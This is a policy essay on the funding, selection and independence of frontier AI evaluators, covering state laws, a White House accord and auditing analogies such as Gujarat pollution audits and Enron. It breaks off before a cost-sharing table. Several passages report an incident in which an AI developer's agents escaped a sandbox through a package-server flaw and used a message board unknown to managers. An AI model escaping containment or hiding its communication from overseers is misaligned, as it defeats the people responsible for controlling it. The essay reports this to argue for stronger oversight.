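A formal right to influence a decision is worth little to people who don't use it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually organises less well than a small group whose members each have a lot. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million each and save 100 million households $20 each. The households would save $2 billion in total, and the developers would lose $500 million. If $1 million of lobbying cuts the rule's chance of passing by two percentage points, a developer that pays for it avoids $2 million in expected costs. If a household spent $10 lobbying for the rule, with the same effect per dollar, its expected gain would be far less than a cent.

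Olson thought that large groups could overcome this by compelling members to contribute or by offering benefits that only contributors receive, as a trade union does when it insures its members. The people who might be harmed by an AI model cannot readily do either. His account therefore predicts that developers will be well represented when governments write rules on evaluation, and that the public will mostly be absent. The online consultation that the OECD held alongside the expert survey is consistent with this prediction. Schuett and colleagues report that it was open to anyone for about two months and drew 45 participants.

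The prediction is not that the public always loses. Donors can pay for campaigns, and LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a small organisation can act on behalf of many people. Some bearers are also large companies. Banks and insurers can afford to lobby for tests of hacking ability, while no comparable industry stands to lose most from an engineered virus. Olson's account thus suggests that cyber risks will get more attention than pandemics, even if pandemics are the greater danger. A public body that appoints bearers' representatives and pays them would reduce the imbalance, but the same lobbying can prevent its creation. (California's legislators dropped a proposed commission from a bill on private evaluators, SB 813.)

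### A model that helps defenders and attackers

Suppose a developer in country A has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Companies in A have the staff to use it and repair their systems. Country B has older systems and few specialists, and criminals there would use the model faster than defenders could. The developer can release the model to everyone, withhold it, or give security teams in both countries access three months before everyone else. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

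| Option | Effect on A | Effect on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Defenders first | +2.5 | −0.5 | +2 |

Suppose country A has 60 million people and country B has 40 million, and everyone votes for what is best for their own country. If only those subject to A's law may vote, they choose full release, the worst option overall. Giving everyone affected an equal vote leads to the same result, because A's residents outnumber B's.

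Weighting votes by stakes does change the result. Between full release and defenders first, A has 0.5 at stake and B has 4.5, so defenders first wins. It also beats no release, by 2.5 to 0.5. Full unanimity would allow B to block the model, but A could pay B $1 billion to accept defenders first, and both would gain. (The criminals gain too, but a measure of stakes that rests on a theory of justice, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's does, can leave out a thief's profit.)

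The weak point is the −5, which is only an estimate before release. B's government has reason to inflate it, and A's has reason to dispute it. But proportional influence requires only a rough comparison in this case. Even if B's loss from full release were two thirds smaller than estimated, the defenders-first option would still win, provided the other figures stayed the same.

Governments have begun to make such choices without giving foreigners a vote. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Such an order keeps a model from both foreign attackers and foreign defenders. It also makes the two principles harder to separate, because it restricts what foreigners may use and they have no vote on it. More restrictions may follow. In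 a survey that closed shortly before the order, the institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

### Public tolerance and developers' thresholds

Surveys suggest people want very low risks from AI. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

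These answers are hard to reconcile. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, so a 1% chance of death equals the risk of 300,000 flights. Yet about half of the respondents did not refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe when the benefits were large enough. If everyone answered both questions, more than four in ten wanted aviation's standard but did not rule out a risk far above it. The delay was also hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting it. The survey is good evidence that Australians want more caution, but it only weakly supports any particular limit.

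Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a larger poll, which asked about beliefs rather than tolerance. Of 3,543 Australians, 65% said AI creates more problems than it solves, and 25% saw a risk of human extinction within 20 years. Australians are a good group to ask because models built mostly in the United States and China could harm them, and they vote in neither country. But their views may differ from those of people who live where the developers pay wages and taxes.

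A deliberative exercise, in which people study a problem and discuss it before answering, could show whether these views last. Public exercises on AI have often dealt with other questions. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, but not to set a limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

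Developers' thresholds are mostly conditional. If a model reaches a given ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It required safeguards that would sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm, but did not specify how low the probability had to be.

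That omission is typical. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These scores depend on criteria that Stelling and colleagues adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they apply to documents, which companies revise and may not follow. The respondents in Australia reacted to risks of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, but the developers gave no comparable number, so it is impossible to say whether developers accept more risk than the public does.

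Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the accepted risk more than doubles after eight releases, without any company deciding to double it. A limit set by a government or by the people who bear the harm would not rise with each release.

### Expertise, secrecy and vetoes

Critics of public control argue that most people know too little to judge frontier models. For this reason, some of Schuett and colleagues' respondents doubted that the public, or even the people most affected, could give useful input. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should gain influence by persuading voters rather than by having extra votes. This works well for setting the acceptable level of risk, since an engineer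 has no special knowledge of how much danger a stranger should face, but less well for questions that mix facts and values, such as whether an estimate of "between 0.1% and 3%" meets a 1% limit. A panel of people who bear the harm could settle that question by stating in advance how much doubt it will tolerate, and leave the estimate to experts.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because those who bear the harm cannot judge results that are kept from them. A few representatives could read the full results under a duty of confidentiality, as members of some parliamentary committees do with intelligence reports, and the evaluator could publish the details once the developer had fixed any flaws. Until then, the people they represent would have to trust them. The developer can publish the thresholds themselves without delay, because they would not help an attacker.

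People who bear the harm can have a share of influence over a release without having a veto. One objection is that somebody will always be at risk, so giving them power would stop every release. But in the example of the two countries, weighted votes led to a release that a veto would have blocked. Withholding a model also harms people. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveys American voters, summarises the case against new rules, which is that they could forfeit AI's benefits and cede strategic ground to China. Proportional influence also counts the stakes of people who would benefit from a model.

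### Whether deciding requires paying

Fiscal equivalence, the principle that those who decide should also pay, has a sound basis. People tend to overspend other people's money, as the exposed towns did when the whole country paid for their tests. On this view, those who bear the harm should contribute to the cost of evaluation if they want to govern it.

Past voting rules give reason to be wary of making people pay for a say in decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that older voting systems excluded people without property, partly on the theory that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. Dahl worried that the all-affected principle might likewise give bigger taxpayers more voice. For AI, a payment requirement would exclude a rural hospital that an attack might close, but keep a large bank that the attack might only embarrass. A small, equal fee would exclude fewer people, but it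 would do little to discourage overspending, which was the reason for charging it.

Linking payment to decisions is supposed to make sure that the people who choose feel the consequences. People at risk already feel the consequences of too little testing, even if they pay nothing, but they may not feel the cost of too much. A fixed budget gives them a reason to limit testing without charging them. If a panel of people at risk receives $160 million a year from a levy on developers, it can buy only eight tests at $20 million each, so money it spends testing for one harm can't be spent testing for another.

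A budget does not limit how long the panel can delay a model, because the losses from delay fall on the people who would have used the model. Some of these people, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model might help to find, should therefore sit on the panel. The panel would also have to pay its members, or only people who could afford to serve unpaid would do so.

Developers can prevent most of these harms at the lowest cost, so they should pay most of the cost of evaluating them. But if paying also gave them the right to decide, they would choose the tests for their own models and set the limits those models had to meet.

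## Who pays for and controls frontier evaluation today

Developers run most of the tests on their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 75 of the system cards that developers publish with new models. It traces who carried out each evaluation cited in the cards and who funds that evaluator. It classes 68% of the 519 evaluations as internal, which leaves about 166 by other evaluators, or just over two per card.

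### Who stands behind the outside tests

There are few outside evaluators, and the same names recur in different developers' cards. Some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. With so few evaluators, some clustering would occur even if funders picked them at random, but the researchers found significantly more than chance would produce.

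Outside evaluations are less independent than they look when the evaluators share a funder. If one foundation supports three evaluators, its view of which risks deserve attention may shape all three reports that a developer receives from them.

The researchers could map only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so the true network may be denser. A count of system cards also misses tests of models that never go on sale, such as the prototype in the July breach. An automated quiz that runs overnight and a team's month of attempts to break a model's safeguards can each count as one evaluation, so a share of evaluations doesn't measure a share of effort. Developers also choose what to cite, and they have more reason to leave out an outside test that went badly than one that went well.

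Developers are less thorough about some harms that fall on other people. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, from the same conference, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, 248 outside sources, and interviews with developers. It covered bias, fairness, privacy, environmental costs and labour. The developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and on environmental impact it was declining, as one would expect if companies spend less on tests that matter mainly to outsiders. The two papers count different things, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

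### Money from developers

A developer pays for internal tests as part of the cost of building a model, and its executives decide how much time the testers get. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report based on OpenAI emails. According to that report, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face breach, and executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks.

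Developers also decide whether outsiders test their models at all. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework 25% on third-party replication of its evaluations. The framework provides for outside testing if OpenAI decides that a release warrants a deeper look, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for more thorough checks, which may include work by outside evaluators. A developer could therefore comply fully with such a framework without ever using outside evaluators.

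Some developers pay outside organisations directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds tests, lists its larger clients on its *Support Us* page. According to the page, it developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI, and audited the data for the company in 2026. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind, built a software engineering test with METR, advised the EU AI Office, which supervises frontier developers in Europe, and worked for investment firms such as Bridgewater.

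That overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. Barring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would leave governments with very few people to hire. Disclosure is a less restrictive safeguard, and Epoch AI's list is a good example. However, the organisation says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, so outsiders who use such lists to map the field can miss small contracts.

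Developers can also support evaluators without paying them. METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for their inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. But *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of prepaid model access (API credits) that OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

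The credits probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000 to provide, since that is the price a customer would have paid. METR could have afforded to buy them, as $400,000 is about 3% of the $13.6 million it received in 2024. But it would then have been paying the company it was investigating, which is also an odd arrangement for an independent evaluator. A small evaluator with a budget of $1 million would have had to accept the gift or do without.

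Free credits give a developer more influence over an evaluator than a completed payment does, because the developer can withdraw them partway through the work. There is no sign that OpenAI threatened to do so. The limits it placed on the inquiry's scope restricted the findings far more than the credits are likely to have. An evaluator can replace the $400,000 with money from another source, but it still needs the developer's permission for access.

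### Money from donors

Philanthropy funds much of the outside evaluation that developers do not pay for. METR reported in August 2026 that it had roughly $71 million in commitments, more than five times what it received in 2024. This comparison overstates its growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Even so, the commitments make METR a large organisation for this field.

The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls it the largest funder of AI safety "by far", though AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so its staff have a good deal of influence over which evaluators exist and which risks they study, though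 the evaluators choose the particular tests.

Neither of the two economic principles implies that donors should pay. Donors did not create the risk, and they are no more exposed to it than other people. They pay because they care about the outcome, and because one rich donor can fund a public good alone, whereas a million households would each wait for someone else to pay. The people the tests protect pay nothing and have no say in how the money is spent. Like a funding levy, a donation pays for tests but gives the developer no reason to build a safer model.

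Donors can also stop giving. Suppose one foundation provides $9 million of an evaluator's $15 million annual budget. If the foundation turns to another cause, the evaluator has to cut its work by 60% or quickly find other money, most obviously from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the job. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a pooled fund, so that an evaluator's income would no longer depend on a single company or donor.

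### Money from governments

Two government bodies regularly test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the national standards agency, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Congress first set aside money for it in 2024, and the amount, up to $10 million, was less than METR, a private non-profit, received that year.

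Of all the funding sources, tax money comes closest to payment by the people who bear the harm, since most taxpayers face some risk from cyberattacks and epidemics. But funding evaluation has given taxpayers little control over it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as currently voluntary and says that few developers take part. A government institute can design and fund a test, but it needs the developer's consent to run it on an unreleased model.

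The tests also tend not to cover what failed in July. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside assessors mostly measure what a model can do and seldom examine a company's security, internal controls and governance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, whereas on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in a package server and used a message board that managers did not know about. A team that tested only the model's answers, from its own offices, would not have found the flaw or the message board.

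This kind of access burdens the developer more than providing credits does, because the developer has to give outsiders desks, passes and staff time, and accept a higher risk that trade secrets will leak. More money for evaluators will not secure this access unless the developer agrees to it or a law requires it.

### California's optional evaluators

California has written rules for evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements, the designation criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation.

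The act's one sentence on payment allows an IVO to "accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. A developer that pays $2 million for an assessment cannot promise another $500,000 for a favourable report. It can still hire a different IVO next year if it dislikes this year's report, and evidence from other kinds of auditing suggests that auditors respond to that possibility. The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, and the agency's procedures must treat a conflict that impairs independence as possible grounds for losing the designation.

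The first version of the bill was much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of successive drafts. Under the first draft, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified models as safe and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. The state could have charged the organizations fees to cover its costs. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

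Legislators first removed the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission. They then dropped the fees, and later the commission, leaving the work to an existing agency. Under the final act, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but isn't conclusive.

Losing the presumption was probably good for anyone who might have to sue, because they would otherwise have had to overcome a certificate from a private body that the developer may well have been paying. But the presumption was also the main reason for a developer to seek certification. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer would buy it voluntarily if the certificate cut its expected damages by $10 million, but not if the audit were only one piece of evidence among many and cut them by $1 million.

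Dropping the fees also shifted a cost to California's taxpayers, because the act appropriates no money and the agency has to do the work from whatever budget it has. An earlier draft would have taken effect only if the legislature also passed a companion bill, AB 1405, which in its 2025 text would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and pay a fee. Auditors are legally responsible for paying such a small funding levy, but they can add it to the price of an audit, and it gives neither them nor developers a reason to make a model safer.

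People at risk have little part in this. The agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of groups, including auditors, AI companies, universities, and consumer, labour and civil society organisations. It must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help with the standards. The agency may invite a water company that fears an attack, but it doesn't have to. Olson would have expected this, because few of the people at risk have a reason to lobby for a seat.

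They will not learn much from the published reports either, because the act does not require those reports to include audit results. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

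### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Unlike California, Illinois requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", under a provision of SB 315 quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

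Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with that part of the law, much of which concerns the framework the developer itself writes. If the developer promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before each release, an auditor can check that it did. If it promises very little, it can pass the audit even with a risky model. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks low scores, which suggests that many developers have promised little so far.

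A compliance audit is still worth having. An auditor who returns each year may notice when a company stops running a test it once thought necessary. A company that knows someone will check its promises has a reason to keep them, although it also has a reason to make fewer. The state could counter the incentive to promise less by writing minimum tests into law, which would give auditors a standard the developer had not drafted.

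One audit report might satisfy both California and Illinois. A developer could hire an IVO designated in California for its Illinois audit, and the California agency is supposed to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. But Congress could override state AI laws, as some of its members have tried to do.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of control to which the companies committed. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor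 or evaluator will assess both the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

The accord's scope is its best feature. It covers training as well as deployment, so it should apply to an internal prototype that never gets a system card. It also commits the companies to controls against their models hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, as happened in July. Because the companies accepted outside assessment of these controls, an auditor would have to examine how the developer contains a model as well as what the model can do.

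The accord is much weaker on control of the auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to settle standards among themselves. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports that he also thought it very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, a view that conflicts with the plan's reliance on outside auditors.

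Two months later, on 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which closed some of the gaps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies were to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The statement is less firm about the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the same date.

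The word "hire" means that each developer selects and pays its own auditor. Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the standards they would presumably check. That may reflect how long standards take to write, and an experienced auditor could help write better ones. But an auditor who helps draft a company's rules and then checks the company against them is partly reviewing its own work, which the rules for financial auditors generally try to prevent.

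The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), do not require a company to publish the findings or send them to the government. A committee of outside directors can be tougher than the managers who want to release a model, but directors are responsible chiefly to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh a wider public interest. Hugging Face, or a hospital with vulnerable servers, would not learn of a weakness in a developer's sandboxes unless the committee chose to disclose it.

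Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", and according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm, because the American people suffer the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. The accord directly changes none of those three. It could still help those who want a law, since companies that have already hired auditors will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

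### Payer, selector and decider

The table lists who fills each role under current arrangements and, for comparison, under the abandoned first draft of SB 813. The people who may be harmed appear as taxpayers and, in California, as possible plaintiffs. Only the SB 813 draft gives an evaluator a power that a developer would have reason to fear.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who decides what follows |
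|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal tests | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluators that donors fund, such as METR | Donors, sometimes with free credits from the developer | Donors choose whom to fund, and the developer chooses whom to admit | Developer |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Taxpayers | Government, with the developer's consent to access | Developer, unless the government uses other powers |
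| SB 813, first draft | Certifying bodies, through fees, for the state's costs | The Attorney General designates the bodies | The certifying body, which can withdraw a certificate |
| SB 813 as enacted | Developer for any audit, taxpayers for the state's work | Developer, which need not choose anyone | Developer, though a court may weigh the audit in a lawsuit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the requirements of the law |
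| White House accord | Developer | Developer | A committee of the developer's board |

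## How the source of payment affects an evaluator's findings

Under most current arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator of its own models. A law could still require the developer to pay but have someone else choose the evaluator. The best evidence on whether this would make evaluators more honest comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor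 could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose about half at random for the new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

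- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

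The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system to see how honestly auditors ordinarily reported. The auditors had reported soot and dust above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the colleges found levels above it at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant then passes and the reading doesn't look suspicious.

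Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

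The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that risked a severe penalty. If a developer can decide what follows from a bad evaluation, an honest evaluator may have little effect on the developer's behaviour.

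### What the experiment cannot separate

The random assignment, central payment, higher flat fee and re-checks all began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected them to depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If auditors were not assigned, plants would be free to rehire lenient ones, so an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

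The bonus for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but it is weaker evidence than the random comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

The plants in the new system also paid nothing, because the researchers had raised the money for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether companies can pay into a pool without gaining influence over it. A levy on the plants would not have given any one auditor a reason to please any one plant, but the plants together might have lobbied over how the pool spent their money.

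Frontier evaluations would be harder to re-check than measurements of a chimney's smoke, which anyone with the right equipment can repeat. A second evaluator can repeat a test of a model only if the developer has kept that version and grants access to it. Random assignment would also often choose among only three or four organisations able to evaluate frontier models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year where it needs time to learn a client's business.

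### Credit ratings

A rating agency estimates how likely a company is to repay its bonds. American agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and rose to match them after S&P began doing the same.

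S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer was likely to pay large fees or had weak credit. A general change in S&P's methods in 1974 would not easily explain that pattern. Another study, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Frontier AI has so few developers that almost every client is a large one.

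Changing when evaluators are paid does not remove their incentive to please clients. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required bond issuers to pay before seeing their ratings. But an issuer could still take its next bond to another agency. California's ban on audit fees that depend on the result likewise leaves clients free to change auditors.

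### Company audits after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act limits the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. The company still pays its auditor. Three former heads of the federal securities regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress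 did not require it.

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, which rises with their market value. A company cannot reduce this fee by hiring a lenient auditor, and no single company pays enough to threaten the PCAOB's budget. The securities regulator approves that budget and appoints its board members.

The system has had its own failures. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, recruited staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let it revise the files before they were inspected. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Re-checks work only if auditors cannot predict which audits will be chosen. The PCAOB is also politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the securities regulator, but the Senate did not pass the proposal.

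*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. A government would have to approve its standards. The body would help most where each developer hires its own auditor, as under the White House accord. It would need to read the auditors' files, including the developers' secrets in them.

### Five ways to pay an evaluator

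| Design | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the fee | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Developer | Developer | Developer and evaluator negotiate | Depends on the contract |
| Pooled fund | Developers together | The fund | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules and terms of access |
| Statutory fees | Regulated companies | A public agency | Legislature or agency | The agency, within secrecy laws |
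| General taxation | Taxpayers | A public agency | Legislature, through the budget | The agency, within secrecy laws and terms of access |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors fund it, the developer admits it | Donor and evaluator agree on a grant | Evaluator, within terms of access |

Hiring an evaluator directly is quick, and it works well when a developer wants to find its own flaws, because a lenient evaluator would be a waste of money. A conflict of interest arises when the report is meant to persuade outsiders. If losing a client would cost an evaluator $2 million in future profit, and an honest, unfavorable report makes that loss 50 percentage points more likely, honesty costs the evaluator $1 million on average. If someone re-checks a fifth of all reports and always catches a false one, the fine for a false report has to exceed $5 million to make honesty more profitable. If an outside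 body assigns the evaluator and the client has no say in its future work, honesty costs the evaluator nothing and a small fine is enough.

A pooled fund would prevent a developer from choosing and directly paying its evaluator. In a plan published by Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company in 2025, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

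Capital spending is a flawed choice, because a developer that rents its data centres may have little of it. A voluntary fund also depends on its contributors' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. All the contributors would benefit from a lenient standard, even if none could pick its own evaluator. From 1954, American cigarette companies pooled their research money in what became the Council for Tobacco Research. They promised independent science, but their lawyers chose some of the projects, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used the council to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

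Statutory fees are compulsory, so a company that dislikes the results cannot withdraw its money. A drug company pays the US Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million to review an application that includes clinical data. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If the finding is correct, the fees did harm because the agency had promised speed in return for them, even though no company could buy an approval.

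The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, partly by billing them more than $300 an hour for staff time. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could recover. A slow review would then cost the regulator money, even if the applicant's design caused the delay. Fees are also awkward in a shrinking industry, because when plants close, the remaining ones have to cover their share of the regulator's fixed costs. An AI regulator with five or six payers would have the same problem if two of them merged.

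Funding an evaluator from general taxation removes the payer's influence over it but makes the evaluator depend on the politicians who set its budget. During the 2010s the British government cut the Environment Agency's grant for environmental protection in England by about two thirds, and the agency took far fewer samples from rivers. Few voters notice such a cut when it happens. A developer that wants weaker tests may find it cheaper to lobby for a smaller budget than to influence the tests themselves.

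Donors cannot make a developer do anything, and some may own shares in one. They also influence which harms get attention. METR's plans, announced with its new funding in August 2026, include studies of autonomous abilities, AI systems that improve themselves, monitoring and incidents. Studies of a model's effects on people's privacy or jobs would need another donor.

### Dividing a $100 million fund among developers

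A compulsory pooled fund needs a rule for dividing its costs. Suppose three developers must pay $100 million a year between them. The table shows, using invented figures, what each would owe if the fund charged in proportion to revenue, training compute, or an assessor's estimate of expected external harm.

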